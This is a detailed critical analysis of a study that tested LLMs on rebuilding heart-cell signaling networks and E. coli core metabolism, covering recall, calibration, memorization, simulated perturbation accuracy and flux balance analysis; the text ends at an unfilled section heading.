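The frequencies depend strongly on the temperature setting, as Tewari and colleagues acknowledge, and this is the test's main weakness. At a low temperature, an LLM gives almost the same answer every time, so a wrong link could appear in all ten runs and get a confidence of 100% without any better evidence for it. The calibration curves therefore describe these LLMs at a temperature of 1.0 and could look quite different at another setting.

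The result also depends on the curated network used to score the LLMs. If that network omits a real link, an LLM that lists the link in every run will appear overconfident.

The reviewer had also asked for a precision–recall curve, which shows how precision changes as one accepts only higher-confidence links. Tewari and colleagues replied that each link is either in the curated network or not, and that they saw no defensible threshold to vary. But they could have used the number of runs that contained a link as the threshold, and computed precision and recall for links that appeared at least once, at least twice, and so on up to ten times. The results would depend on temperature, as the calibration analysis does, but they would give biologists an idea of how much they would gain by discarding links that appear only occasionally.

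### Are the extra links wrong?

Tewari and colleagues call a link a "false positive" if an LLM listed it but the curated network doesn't contain it. The reviewer who asked for precision suggested that some of these links might be real, and that finding interactions the curators missed could be one of the most important uses of LLMs. The team agreed that some might be real and noted that researchers may have discovered some of them only after the curated networks were published, but it did not check any of them against the literature.

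The answer keys are certainly incomplete. When Van de Graaf and colleagues searched two databases for links missing from the growth network, they found some that improved its predictions. In one, protein kinase C attaches phosphate groups to itself, and in another, CaMKII, an enzyme that responds to calcium, attaches them to CREB. If the answer key still lacked one of these links, an LLM that correctly listed it would have received a lower precision score.

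When Rogers and colleagues extended the fibroblast network, they searched more than 100 studies and accepted an addition only if at least two independent studies supported it. Such a rule excludes some real interactions because only one laboratory has reported them.

But this doesn't mean that most of the extra links are real or belong in a model of a heart cell. A link may exist only in another type of cell, or it may be indirect. In the noradrenaline chain, for example, an LLM might list the receptor as activating protein kinase A and leave out cyclic AMP, which carries the signal between them. That link is biologically reasonable, but the researchers would count one false positive and two missing links.

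Claude and GPT had many false positives in common. The team suggests investigating whether these shared links reflect newly discovered interactions. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the two LLMs were independent, but they were probably trained on many of the same papers and websites, so they could share the same mistakes.

Simulations test the extra links only indirectly. When the team kept those links in the simulated networks, the match with experiments improved substantially for the fibroblast network but hardly at all for the other two.

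Biologists could check the extra links directly and fairly easily. They could take a random sample, without knowing which LLM had produced each link, and search the literature for evidence that each one is real, direct and present in the right type of cell. Even a hundred links would show roughly how much precision understates the LLMs' performance. Until someone does this, it is safer to read precision as agreement with the curators than as the share of links that are true.

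### The exact gene list

The same reviewer considered the ready-made gene list unrealistic and proposed adding unrelated genes to test whether the LLM leaves them out.

The list helps the LLMs a great deal by reducing the number of possible links. The roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes allow some 400 million links, compared with 11,236 among the nodes of the growth network. If the list contains the beta-adrenergic receptor, CREB and several proteins from the pathway between them, an LLM can also guess that the curators meant to include that pathway. The recall figures therefore probably overstate how well the same LLMs would do if they had to choose the genes themselves.

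Tewari and colleagues replied that biological networks are never completely known, so there is no "ground truth" for which genes are absent from them. They therefore preferred to test whether the LLMs could find links that the curated networks contain.

This reply is only partly convincing. Nobody can prove that a gene plays no role in heart-cell growth, but the same uncertainty applies to links. The team still counted 11,045 absent links as negatives when it calculated precision and accuracy, and warned that some might be real. It could have treated added genes the same way. Genes active only in the eye or the nose, for example, would make reasonable decoys for a heart network. If an LLM connected them to everything else as readily as it connected the real nodes, that would be a warning sign, even if one or two of the connections later turned out to be true.

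The requirement to give at least one interaction would make such a test harder to interpret, because an LLM that followed it literally would have to connect the decoys to something. The researchers would need to change the prompt to let the LLM answer that a gene has no known links to the others.

### Could the LLMs have memorized the answers?

The curated networks came out long before the LLMs in the study were trained. The supplement to the paper that introduced the stretch network, for instance, lists all of the network's reactions. Such a list may have been in an LLM's training data, in which case the LLM could reproduce part of it from memory, in addition to what it had learned from the hundreds of papers the curators relied on.

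The difference matters because biologists would want to use an LLM for networks that nobody has built yet, where its memory of the original experiments would help but there would be no finished network to remember. If some of the recall comes from the published reaction lists, the LLMs would do worse on a new network than the 24–65% found in the study.

Tewari and colleagues didn't test for memorization. Their results make it unlikely that the LLMs had memorized the complete reaction lists, though they may have memorized parts of them. The best run missed more than a third of the links, and 33 links in the growth network never appeared in any LLM's answers. An LLM that had memorized a published list should also do about equally well on links to genes and links to receptors, because the list contains both. Instead, the LLMs did best on pathways that appear in many papers and textbooks.

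Researchers could test for memorization with a network published after the LLM's training ended, or one its curators have not yet released. They could also give an LLM the first half of a published reaction list and see whether it continues with the same reactions in the same order, which would be hard to explain without memorization. These checks may be even more important for later LLMs, because the team has put its code and all the LLMs' answers online, where companies could collect them as training data.

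## Why did the simulated responses match experiments so rarely?

Tewari and colleagues took each list of links from the LLMs, deleted every link that was absent from the curated network, turned the rest into equations with Netflux, and simulated the same experiments they had used for the curated networks. The perturbation accuracies therefore describe how these pruned networks behave in a simulation. Unlike other studies, this one never asked the LLMs directly what a drug or a hormone would do to a cell, so an LLM could score badly even if it would have answered a question about the drug correctly.

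The pruning had a practical purpose. The LLMs' answers included no rule for combining several inputs to the same node. Every link in a pruned network also appears in the curated one, so the team could copy the curators' AND rules. It also used the settings from the curators' original publications. The LLM-built networks thus had a good deal of help, but they still matched few experiments:

| Network | Experiments | Curated network | LLM-built, lowest | LLM-built, highest |
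|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-cell growth | 114 | 94.74% (108) | 6.14% (7) | 33.33% (38) |
| Fibroblast activation | 83 | 81.93% (68) | 16.87% (14) | 21.69% (18) |
| Response to stretch | 172 | 77.33% (133) | 5.81% (10) | 14.53% (25) |

Tewari and colleagues report the percentages, and the numbers in brackets are the whole numbers of experiments that fit them. The original publications give slightly different scores for the curated networks. For example, Ryall's doctoral dissertation, *Systems Analysis of the Cardiac Myocyte Hypertrophy Signaling Network*, reports 109 matches out of 114 for the growth network. Differences this small don't matter when the gap is 60 percentage points or more.

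Tewari and colleagues report 171 stretch experiments, but the correct number is almost certainly 172. Their three percentages for this network fit whole numbers of matches out of 172, but not out of 171. For example, ten matches out of 172 is 5.81%, while ten out of 171 would be 5.85%. Tan and colleagues, who assembled the test, also counted 172.

### The response to angiotensin II and isoproterenol

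A stressed heart cell partly returns to the pattern of gene activity it had before birth, which biologists call the fetal gene program. The hormone angiotensin II and the drug isoproterenol can both trigger this. The genes for the hormones ANP and BNP become more active, as do those for one form of the muscle protein myosin (βMHC) and a form of actin normally found in skeletal muscle. The transcription factor GATA4 also increases, and the cell grows. The genes for the calcium pump SERCA and another form of myosin (αMHC) become less active.

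The curated growth network reproduces this whole pattern. Tewari and colleagues found that the LLM-built networks reproduced only parts of it. The best match was for the rise in ANP after isoproterenol, in the networks built from GPT's answers.

The LLMs covered the early steps well but the links to genes poorly, so simulated isoproterenol can switch on the receptor and the messengers downstream of it without changing the activity of most genes.

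The simulations can also easily miss decreases, because a simulated gene can only become less active if it was active to begin with. In the simplest case, a gene's only link is an inhibition. The gene is active at rest, because the NOT rule gives 1 when the inhibitor is absent, and its activity falls when the inhibitor appears. If the LLM missed that link, the gene has no inputs, so its activity stays at 0 and the simulation shows no change where the experiment found a decrease.

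### What a missing link does to a chain

Recall counts links one at a time, but a simulated experiment usually depends on several links in a row. The route from isoproterenol through CREB to a gene, for example, has five links. Suppose an LLM recovers each link with a probability of 0.6, which is close to the best recall in the study. If each link's chance of being in the list is independent of the others, the probability that all five are there is

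$$0.6^5 = 0.078$$

or about 8%. Short chains survive more often, and the effect of recall is steep:

| Probability of recovering each link | Chain of three links intact | Chain of five links intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% |

Under these assumptions, an LLM would have to recover about 87% of the links to keep half of all five-link chains intact. A recall of 60% would leave nearly all of the long chains broken.

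In a simple chain, the simulation fails because a link is missing rather than because the chain is long. The signal does weaken from link to link, but with the settings that Tan and colleagues chose for the stretch network, a signal that enters a five-link chain at 0.7 is still at about 0.44 at the end, far above the 5% threshold for counting a change.

### Parallel routes, AND rules and uneven gaps

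Real networks are more complicated than a single chain, and some of the complications make an intact route more likely. If two completely separate five-link routes lead to the same gene and either is enough, the probability that at least one is intact rises from 8% to 15%. If every step has its own backup, the probability rises to 42%.

The growth network contains many such alternatives. Ryall found two patterns especially common in it. In one, a node acts on another through two different intermediates, and in the other, two nodes act on the same two targets. This may be one reason the best score for an LLM-built network came from the growth network.

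Khalilimeybodi and colleagues found that the curated growth network can usually tolerate the loss of any single reaction. But the LLMs missed between 69 and 119 of its 191 links, so the alternative routes that could have compensated for a missing link were often missing too.

AND rules make it even less likely that a signal gets through. If a gene needs signals from two separate five-link routes, the probability that both are intact is only 0.6%. The stretch network depends heavily on such combinations. Tan and colleagues found that several pathways have to work together to activate all the transcription factors needed for growth and gene activity. Most transcription factors in the network also respond to only some of the pathways. For instance, cFos depends on the route through Raf1 and the enzymes MEK1 and MEK2, and if that route breaks, no other can replace it.

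Tewari and colleagues don't explain how they handled an AND rule when an LLM had found only one of its two inputs. If the simulation treats the missing input as 0, the node can never switch on. If it drops the missing input, the node responds more readily than the curators intended. The choice could noticeably affect the scores, especially for the stretch network.

The independence assumption is also wrong, because the LLMs' gaps were clustered. Clustering can help or hurt, depending on how the gaps are grouped. If an LLM recovered every step in 60% of the chains and none in the others, 60% of the chains would be intact, instead of the 8% expected under independence. Something similar probably happened with textbook pathways such as PI3K–Akt–mTOR, where all three LLMs recovered most of the steps.

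But the gaps also clustered at particular positions in the chains, which makes an intact chain less likely. Suppose an LLM includes each of the first four links with probability 0.7 and the last one with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.6, but only 5% of the chains are intact. If an LLM listed every link except those to genes, its recall could be quite high, but every simulated experiment that measures a gene would still show "no change".

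The experiments mostly measure the part of the network that the LLMs covered worst. According to Ryall, the 114 experiments for the growth network test how activating a receptor, at one end of the network, affects transcription factors, genes and cell size, at or near the other end. A single missing link there can also cause many mismatches. If nothing in the model acts on the ANP gene, simulated ANP won't change in response to angiotensin II, isoproterenol or any other stimulus.

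Experiments that block a node are even harder to match. When researchers only add a stimulus, any intact route to the measured node is enough. When they also block a protein, the simulation has to include the route through that protein, or the block has no effect. Blocking experiments make up most of the stretch set and none of the growth set, which may explain part of the difference between the two networks' best scores.

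Tewari and colleagues also think gaps in the pathways are the likely cause of the low scores. In the 2025 preprint, they note that the experiments test interactions that span more than one link. Gaps are almost certainly the cause for the pruned networks, because after pruning, their wiring can differ from the curated network's only by missing links.

It is less clear how much of the mismatch comes from the number of missing links and how much from their position. The team could test this by repeatedly deleting the same number of links at random from the curated network and simulating the result. If these networks matched experiments much more often than the LLM-built ones, the position of the missing links would explain the difference. One reviewer suggested reporting node coverage, which would also help if it included the share of measured nodes that have at least one incoming link.

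### What would a silent network score?

If no signal reaches any measured node in a network, the simulation predicts "no change" for every experiment. This is correct only for experiments in which the researchers found no significant change, so the network's perturbation accuracy equals the share of such experiments in the test set.

Tewari and colleagues don't report that share, but their lowest scores are a strong clue to it. In the 2025 preprint, these were 6.14% for the growth network, 16.87% for the fibroblast network and 5.81% for the stretch network. The 2026 version has the same three numbers, although the team had replaced all the LLMs and the new ones had listed different links. The preprint gives only one value for the stretch network, 5.81%, which suggests that all 30 networks had the same score.

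Networks with different links kept matching exactly the same number of experiments, which is probably not a coincidence. Most likely, the lowest-scoring networks showed no change in any simulation, so they matched only the experiments that found "no change". The test sets would then contain 7, 14 and 10 such results respectively. This is an inference from the scores, and none of the publications confirms it.

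The known details of the stretch experiments fit this reading. Tan and colleagues describe seven cases in which their curated network wrongly predicted that blocking a node would have an effect. In one, it predicted that blocking Ras would reduce the activity of ERK1 and ERK2. These seven experiments probably found no change, and a total of ten would include them and a few more that the curated network predicted correctly.

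A stretch network could also fail to respond at all. Every experiment in the set begins with stretch, which enters the network through a handful of sensors, and the LLMs covered this first stage poorly. If a list lacked all the links from stretch to the sensors, the stimulus would not enter the network, even if every link after the sensors were correct.

Tewari and colleagues don't report a perturbation accuracy for the null predictor, their network with no links. Anyone could check the inference by simulating that network or by counting the "no change" entries in the lists of test results.

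If the inference is right, silence fully explains the lowest scores. The fibroblast networks probably scored higher (17–22%) than the stretch networks (6–15%) only because the fibroblast set contains more "no change" results. By the same inference, the best fibroblast network matched only four more experiments than a silent one would, compared with 15 more for the best stretch network and 31 more for the best growth network.

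### Comparison with guessing

Random guessing among the three outcomes would match a third of the experiments on average. If only 7 of the 114 growth experiments found no change, the other 107 found an increase or a decrease. Always predicting the more common of those two would match at least 54 experiments, without any knowledge of the individual molecules.

| Network | Silent network (inferred) | Best LLM-built network | Random guessing, on average | Always the more common direction, at least |
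|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-cell growth (114) | 7 | 38 | 38 | 54 |
| Fibroblast activation (83) | 14 | 18 | 28 | 35 |
| Response to stretch (172) | 10 | 25 | 57 | 81 |

The inferred number of "no change" results affects the last column but not the column for guessing. The best of the 30 growth networks did exactly as well as random guessing, and every fibroblast and stretch network did worse.

Most of the mistakes behind the below-chance scores are probably missing responses. A pruned network contains only links that the curators also accepted, so it is unlikely to reverse most responses. It can still get a direction wrong, though. If a protein activates a gene by one route and inhibits it by another, and only the inhibiting route survives pruning, the simulation may show a decrease where the curated network shows an increase.

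If a network wrongly predicts an increase, a laboratory could spend months on a useless drug target. If it wrongly predicts no change, the laboratory could overlook a good target, but a biologist who knows that the network has many gaps would not take a "no change" prediction very seriously.

It would therefore help to know how often each network predicted a change, and how often it got the direction right when it did. Suppose a growth network predicted a change in 35 experiments and got the direction right in 31 of them. Together with the seven "no change" results, it would match 38 experiments, or 33%, the same as random guessing. But when it predicted a change, it would be right almost 90% of the time. Tewari and colleagues report only the overall share of matches, so readers can't tell whether their best networks were like this.

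### Keeping the extra links

In practice, a biologist who wants an LLM to build a new network can't prune it, because there is no curated network to compare it with. Tewari and colleagues therefore also simulated the complete lists, including the links they had counted as false positives.

The extra links made little difference for the growth and stretch networks, where some scores rose slightly and others fell. For the fibroblast network, the complete lists did substantially better than the pruned ones. The complete networks were larger than the curated ones on average, and Tewari and colleagues suggest that the greater density of the Claude and GPT networks may have contributed to the improvement.

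Pruning therefore isn't the main reason for the low scores in two of the three networks. The extra links there evidently repaired few of the broken chains, or did as much harm as good. For the fibroblast network, however, the published range of 16.87–21.69% considerably understates how well the LLMs' full answers could perform in a simulation.

The fibroblast result has several possible explanations. Some of the extra links may be real interactions that the curators missed. Others may be shortcuts that skip a step, such as a link from the receptor straight to protein kinase A. In a simulation, that link still carries the signal to protein kinase A, so the nodes beyond it respond correctly. Pruning removes the shortcut and leaves a gap in the pathway.

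Third, the extra links may have helped simply because there were so many of them. In a dense network, almost every node responds to almost every stimulus. If most of the experiments found a change, which seems likely from the inferred numbers, a network that always responds has a clear advantage over one that doesn't respond, whether or not its links are correct. The LLMs' links were also overwhelmingly activations, at least in the growth network. A dense network of activations will predict an increase in nearly everything after a stimulus, which would score fairly well on a test set with many increases.

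Khalilimeybodi and colleagues tested how arbitrary extra links affect a network that already works. Using an OR rule, they added each of all 11,236 possible new links to the curated growth network, one at a time, and rescored the network on 75 experiments with isoproterenol. The new link lowered the score in 39% of cases, raised it in 2.7%, and had no effect in the rest.

These results don't carry over directly to the LLM-built networks, because adding links to a network full of gaps is less likely to make it worse. If a node doesn't respond, the simulation is already wrong about it in most experiments, so even an arbitrary link that makes it respond has a fair chance of improving the score. Tewari and colleagues could separate this effect from real knowledge by replacing each LLM's extra links with the same number of random ones, keeping the share of inhibitory links the same. If the random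 links improved the fibroblast score just as much, the gain would not be evidence that the LLM's answers were good.

Missing AND rules also complicate the comparison between pruned and complete networks. The curators' AND rules cover only the links in the curated network, so the extra links have none, and Tewari and colleagues don't describe how they combined the extra links with the others. If they used OR, the extra links could switch on nodes that should have required a second signal, which may have cancelled some of the benefit of filling gaps.

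Even an LLM that listed every link in the stretch network correctly would match only about half of the experiments if it used OR in place of every AND, as the test by Tan and colleagues showed. To do better, it would also have to state which inputs a node needs together, and the prompt in this study didn't ask for that.

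## Did the LLMs do better with bacterial metabolism?

One reviewer of the 2025 version objected that three signaling networks were too few, and pointed to metabolic and gene-regulation networks in public databases such as KEGG and Reactome. Tewari and colleagues replied that these databases are collections of reactions and pathways, while they wanted networks that researchers had already turned into simulations and checked against experiments. They added the core metabolism of *E. coli*, which met both conditions.

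The reply justifies using few networks for the simulations, but measuring recall doesn't require a simulation, so the team could have measured it on hundreds of database pathways. The added network also differs from the heart networks in several ways. It belongs to a bacterium, consists of chemical conversions, has fewer reactions to find, and is a standard teaching example. If LLMs do better on it, the study can't show which difference is responsible.

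The core network has 72 metabolites (the small molecules that a cell consumes and produces), 95 reactions and 137 genes. By comparison, Weaver, Keseler and colleagues' model of the whole metabolism has 1,445 genes (*A genome-scale metabolic flux model of Escherichia coli K–12*, 2014).

The LLMs received only the gene list, in batches as before. Of the 95 reactions, 26 have no gene, and another three have only a placeholder. The researchers therefore scored the LLMs on the remaining 66.

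### How flux balance analysis works

In a signaling network, one active protein can activate many others and stay active itself, but in metabolism, a molecule that one reaction consumes is no longer available to another. A reaction also needs all of its ingredients, so a metabolic network doesn't need separate AND rules.

Flux balance analysis uses this bookkeeping to calculate how fast a cell can grow. Like the logic-based equations for signaling, it doesn't need the speeds of individual enzymes, as Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010) explain in *What is flux balance analysis?* The calculation has four parts:

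- **The stoichiometric matrix, $S$**, is a table with a row for each metabolite and a column for each reaction. An entry is negative if the reaction consumes the metabolite, positive if it produces it, and zero otherwise.
- **The steady-state condition, $Sv = 0$**, requires the cell to produce each metabolite exactly as fast as it consumes it. Here $v$ is the list of fluxes, the rates at which the reactions run.
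- **The bounds** give each flux a minimum and a maximum. A one-way reaction has a minimum of zero, for example.
- **The objective** is the quantity to maximize, here the flux of a "biomass reaction" that consumes building blocks in the proportions needed for new cells.

Most networks have more reactions than metabolites, so many sets of fluxes satisfy the equation. Linear programming, a standard mathematical method, finds one that gives the fastest growth.

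As an example, take a cell with four reactions:

1. Food enters the cell, at a rate of at most 12.
2. The cell burns one unit of food to make four units of energy.
3. The cell turns one unit of food into one building block.
4. The cell grows by using up one building block and two units of energy.

With rows for food, building blocks and energy, the steady-state condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \\ v_3 \\ v_4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

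The bottom row gives $v_2 = v_4/2$, and the middle row gives $v_3 = v_4$. The top row then gives $v_1 = v_2 + v_3 = 1.5\,v_4$. Since $v_1$ can't exceed 12, the fastest possible growth is $v_4 = 8$. If an LLM lists the other three reactions but leaves out the third, $v_3$ is zero, so $v_4$ is also zero and the cell can't grow.

### Why there is sometimes no solution

A real cell also spends energy just to stay alive. The core *E. coli* model therefore has a maintenance reaction that consumes ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Orth, Thiele and Fleming's *Primer on Flux Balance Analysis and its applications* gives its minimum flux as 8.39 millimoles per hour for each gram of dry cells.

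Adding a maintenance reaction with a minimum flux of 6 to the example changes the energy balance to $4v_2 - 2v_4 - v_5 = 0$, with $v_5 \geq 6$. The results are then:

| | Growth without maintenance | Growth with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| All four reactions | 8 | 7 |
| No reaction for building blocks | 0 | 0 |
| No reaction for burning food | 0 | No solution |

A cell that can't make building blocks can still burn food to stay alive. If it can't burn food, the energy balance becomes $-2v_4 - v_5 = 0$. Neither flux can be negative and $v_5$ must be at least 6, so no set of fluxes satisfies the equation. Researchers call such a problem infeasible.

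The same thing happens in the full core model when succinate is the only food and there is no oxygen. Orth and colleagues explain that the bacterium then can't make enough ATP for maintenance.

### Recall under a strict rule

The LLM had to write out each conversion in full, mark it as reversible or not, and use the naming system of BiGG, the database the researchers had downloaded the network from.

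Tewari and colleagues then compared each reaction with the columns of the curated matrix. A reaction counted only if its metabolites and their amounts matched a column exactly. An LLM got no credit for a reaction if it named the right enzyme and the main molecules but left out a hydrogen ion. The researchers ignored only whether the LLM had marked the reaction as reversible.

The LLMs recovered 42 to 60 of the 66 reactions, a recall of 63.63–90.90%. The lowest score is close to the best scores for the signaling networks. One likely reason is that an enzyme's gene often points to a particular reaction, while a signaling protein may act on many other proteins. The team reported precision only for the signaling networks, so it is unclear how many incorrect reactions the LLMs also produced.

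Claude and Gemini reproduced glycolysis, which breaks down sugar, and the TCA cycle, which extracts more energy from the products. Both did poorly on the reactions that bring malate and fumarate into the cell. GPT missed a few reactions in both pathways, including the glycolysis steps catalyzed by phosphoglycerate kinase and phosphoglycerate mutase. It also missed lactate dehydrogenase, which converts between lactate and pyruvate, and the reaction that carries lactate across the cell membrane.

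GPT may have had these four reactions right but lost credit for writing them in reverse. All four have negative fluxes when Orth and colleagues simulate growth on glucose, which means they run in the opposite direction to the one written in the curated model. An LLM that wrote phosphoglycerate kinase in the direction used in glycolysis would give every entry the opposite sign. Tewari and colleagues require an exact match and don't mention accepting reversed reactions.

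If the team didn't accept reactions written in the opposite direction from the model's, part of GPT's lower recall may reflect notation rather than missing knowledge. Gemini and Claude would then have written the two glycolysis reactions in the model's unusual direction, which would suggest that they had memorized the BiGG list. This is a hypothesis, but anyone could check it against the team's published code and answers.

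### Growth on 14 carbon sources

For the simulations, Tewari and colleagues again kept only the reactions that matched the curated network. They added the reactions that have no gene, including those for biomass, maintenance, and exchanging nutrients with the surroundings. They then gave each simulated bacterium one carbon source at a time, with uptake capped at 10, and counted any growth rate above 0.000001 as growth. The 14 sources included sugars such as glucose, acids such as acetate and succinate, and two amino acids.

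The researchers took the correct answers from EcoCyc, a database about *E. coli* that records whether the laboratory strain MG1655 grows on each source at 37 °C with oxygen. They took the answer for ethanol from two other publications, which showed that ordinary *E. coli* can't live on ethanol alone.

Most of the LLM-built networks had no feasible solution or didn't grow on any of the sources. A few Gemini and Claude networks had accuracies close to that of the curated network.

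The curated network also makes errors. Orth and colleagues calculate that it grows on ethanol at a rate of 0.67 per hour, although the real bacterium doesn't. They allowed an uptake of 20 rather than 10, but their figures for the energy in ethanol imply that the network would still have ample energy to grow at the lower limit. A network that can't grow on anything gets ethanol right, if an infeasible result counts as "no growth". Tewari and colleagues don't explain how they treated infeasible results or sources that EcoCyc lists as "weak growth" or "inconclusive".

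With only 14 sources, each one is worth about seven percentage points. The 14 results also depend on one another, because growth on different sources uses many of the same reactions.

### How can a network with 90% recall fail to grow?

One missing reaction can reduce a model's predicted growth to zero. When Orth and colleagues remove the gene for enolase, an enzyme in the second half of glycolysis, from the curated model, growth on glucose falls to zero because sugar can no longer reach the TCA cycle. An LLM that listed every scored reaction except the one enolase catalyzes would still have a recall of 98.5%.

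Other foods wouldn't help, because the biomass reaction needs molecules from both ends of glycolysis. A bacterium living on succinate has to make the sugar-like molecules by running part of glycolysis backwards, which also requires enolase.

The same reasoning applies to phosphoglycerate kinase and phosphoglycerate mutase. The core network has no alternative to either enzyme, so a GPT network missing either one couldn't grow on any of the 14 sources. This probably explains why all the successful networks came from Gemini and Claude. If GPT did write the reactions in the opposite direction, the researchers deleted correct reactions before the simulation, and GPT's failure on the growth test is partly an artifact of the scoring.

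Missing the transport reactions for malate and fumarate does much less damage. The bacterium can't take up those two foods, but it can still grow on the other 12, so a network with only these two gaps would give the same results for those 12 as the curated network.

The risk grows quickly with the number of gaps. If 10 of the 66 reactions were indispensable and the LLM omitted reactions at random, a network missing six, as in the best run, would have roughly a 36% chance of containing all ten. With 24 missing, as in the worst run, the chance would be less than 1%. The figure of ten is assumed, and the omissions weren't really random, but the example shows how even the best recall in the study could often produce a network that doesn't grow. As with the broken chains in the signaling networks, it matters which reactions are missing as well as how many.

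A network can fail even with 100% recall, because the simulation used the LLMs' answers about reversibility, which the recall score ignored. Reactions marked as reversible could run in both directions, and all others only in the direction listed. If an LLM listed phosphoglycerate kinase in the model's direction and marked it as irreversible, the LLM would get full credit for recall, but glycolysis would be blocked. Marking an irreversible reaction as reversible can make the simulation's results too optimistic, because some energy-consuming reactions produce energy when they run backwards.

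### What a user would get from one run

Tewari and colleagues call the successful networks a "sparse subset" but don't give a number. A user who runs the prompt once would therefore most likely get a network that can't grow on anything, even if another run of the same LLM would have worked.

A failure in a metabolic network would at least be obvious. *E. coli* is known to grow on glucose, so a simulated *E. coli* that doesn't must be wrong. A user could run the metabolic prompt ten times and discard the networks that don't predict growth. An error in a signaling network is harder to notice, because a missing link produces a prediction of "no change", which looks like an ordinary result.

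This would be less reliable than it sounds, because the researchers removed every incorrect reaction and supplied the missing biomass and transport reactions, which a user without a curated network couldn't do. Growth on the right foods also doesn't prove that the reactions are right. Gong, Huang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Action Entropy* (2026) that different sets of changes to a metabolic network can explain the same growth data.

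Biologists don't normally use a first draft as it stands, either. They begin with an automatic draft, correct it by hand, fill the gaps that prevent growth with as few extra reactions as possible, and then compare the model with experiments (Muzahid, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Metabolic modeling*). The UVA study's methods don't include a gap-filling step, so the growth test compared the LLMs' first drafts with a finished model.

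Drafts from conventional software also have many errors. Gong and colleagues used the automatic tool CarveMe to build models of thousands of microorganisms. Only 3,978 of the models agreed with the laboratory data on growth, while 28,842 did not. Many of the models that disagreed may have been wrong about only one or two nutrients, so the numbers don't show whether the software does better than an LLM.

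Repairing such drafts is also hard. Gong and colleagues trained an AI system to do it and tested the system on 2,212 models it had not seen before. Given 32 attempts at each model, it found a repair that fitted all the growth data for 20.10% of the models.

### Would it work for other organisms?

Tewari and colleagues caution that the high recall may reflect how much researchers have written about *E. coli*, and that LLMs may do worse on less-studied metabolic networks. *Collaborative metabolic curation of an emerging model marine bacterium* describes how decades of laboratory and computer work produced precise maps of *E. coli* metabolism. For thousands of other organisms, software generated most models automatically, and nobody has corrected them by hand.

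Even within *E. coli*, the core network is an easy case. Muzahid and colleagues report that 35% of the bacterium's genes still lack direct experimental evidence of their function, while the core network consists of reactions that biochemistry students learn. Its creators published it as an educational guide, and software for flux balance analysis includes a copy. The LLMs may therefore have seen this exact list of reactions many times in training, so memorization is an even greater concern here than for the heart networks.

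Other evidence also suggests the result may not carry over to less familiar reactions. *Exposing the Molecular Reaction Blind Spots of LLMs with PathwayQA* tested nine LLMs on reactions involving proteins from the Reactome database, and all nine struggled. Its questions and scoring differed from the UVA study's, so the results aren't directly comparable. A better test would use the UVA study's prompt and scoring on a bacterium whose metabolism researchers have worked out only recently.

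## Did newer LLMs do better?

Tewari and colleagues ran the signaling test twice, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 for the July 2025 preprint and GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 for the 2026 version. The newer LLMs' best answers contained more of the curated links than the older LLMs' best answers, and for two of the three networks the best simulation also matched more experiments. But the team changed several other parts of the test at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the newer LLMs.

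The preprint refers to Claude 3.7 as "Claude 4.7" in several places. This misprint is more confusing now than in 2025 because Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.7, which neither run included.

The team switched LLMs after one of the two reviewers called those in the preprint "legacy models" and asked for ChatGPT 5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 instead. The preprint had described its LLMs as current versions. For Claude, this was already out of date, since Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the company's LLMs and their retirement dates, includes versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. The team used newer versions of Claude and Gemini than the reviewer had suggested.

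In their reply, Tewari and colleagues name the new LLMs but don't discuss the complaint. The reviewer never updated it because the editor assessed the revision without consulting the reviewer. The complaint therefore still appears beside the revised paper of July 2026, where a reader could easily take it as a criticism of the newer results.

### The two sets of scores

The team reports the percentages below, and the numbers in brackets are the whole numbers of links or experiments that fit them.

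| | 2025 LLMs | 2026 LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | | |
| Heart-cell growth (191 links) | 26.70–58.12% (51 to 111) | 37.70–63.87% (72 to 122) |
| Fibroblast activation (162 links) | 25.93–50.00% (42 to 81) | 24.07–60.49% (39 to 98) |
| Response to stretch (172 links) | 24.42–48.26% (42 to 83) | 29.07–64.53% (50 to 111) |
| **Perturbation accuracy** | | |
| Heart-cell growth (114 experiments) | 6.14–26.32% (7 to 30) | 6.14–33.33% (7 to 38) |
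| Fibroblast activation (83 experiments) | 16.87–21.69% (14 to 18) | 16.87–21.69% (14 to 18) |
| Response to stretch (172 experiments) | 5.81% (10) | 5.81–14.53% (10 to 25) |

The highest recall rose for every network, by 11, 17 and 28 links. It was 13 to 20 percentage points below the recall of a Pathway Commons database lookup in 2025, but only 3 to 9 points below it in 2026. The lowest recall rose by 21 links for the growth network and 8 for the stretch network, but fell by 3 for the fibroblast network.

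The stretch network improved the most. Apparently, none of its 2025 simulations matched more than ten experiments, while the best one in 2026 matched 25. The best growth network went from 30 matches to 38, which only brought it level with random guessing. The lowest accuracies stayed the same, probably because the worst networks in both runs didn't respond to anything.

The lowest accuracy was 5.81% in both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 final version. It appears to rise between the abstracts, which give ranges of 5–26% and 6–33%, only because the team rounded it down the first time and up the second.

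Recovering more links should help a simulation more than the increase in recall suggests, because a signal usually has to pass through several links in a row. If the chance of recovering each link is independent of the others, the best recall for the stretch network would leave about 3% of five-link chains intact in 2025 and about 11% in 2026. For the fibroblast network, the share would rise from about 3% to 8%. However, the best fibroblast simulation matched 18 experiments in both years.

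The extra fibroblast links may have been in parts of the network that the experiments don't measure, or in chains that were still broken elsewhere. Tewari and colleagues don't comment on the unchanged range, which covers only the pruned networks. The complete fibroblast networks did substantially better in 2026, but the preprint has no comparable result for them, so there may have been progress that the published ranges don't show.

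The newer LLMs had roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the older ones, with small signs of progress in the weak areas. For example, the team wrote in 2025 that the LLMs "could not recall" the fibroblast network's signaling through the angiotensin II receptor. In 2026, it wrote that the LLMs did not recall this signaling consistently.

### What else changed between the runs

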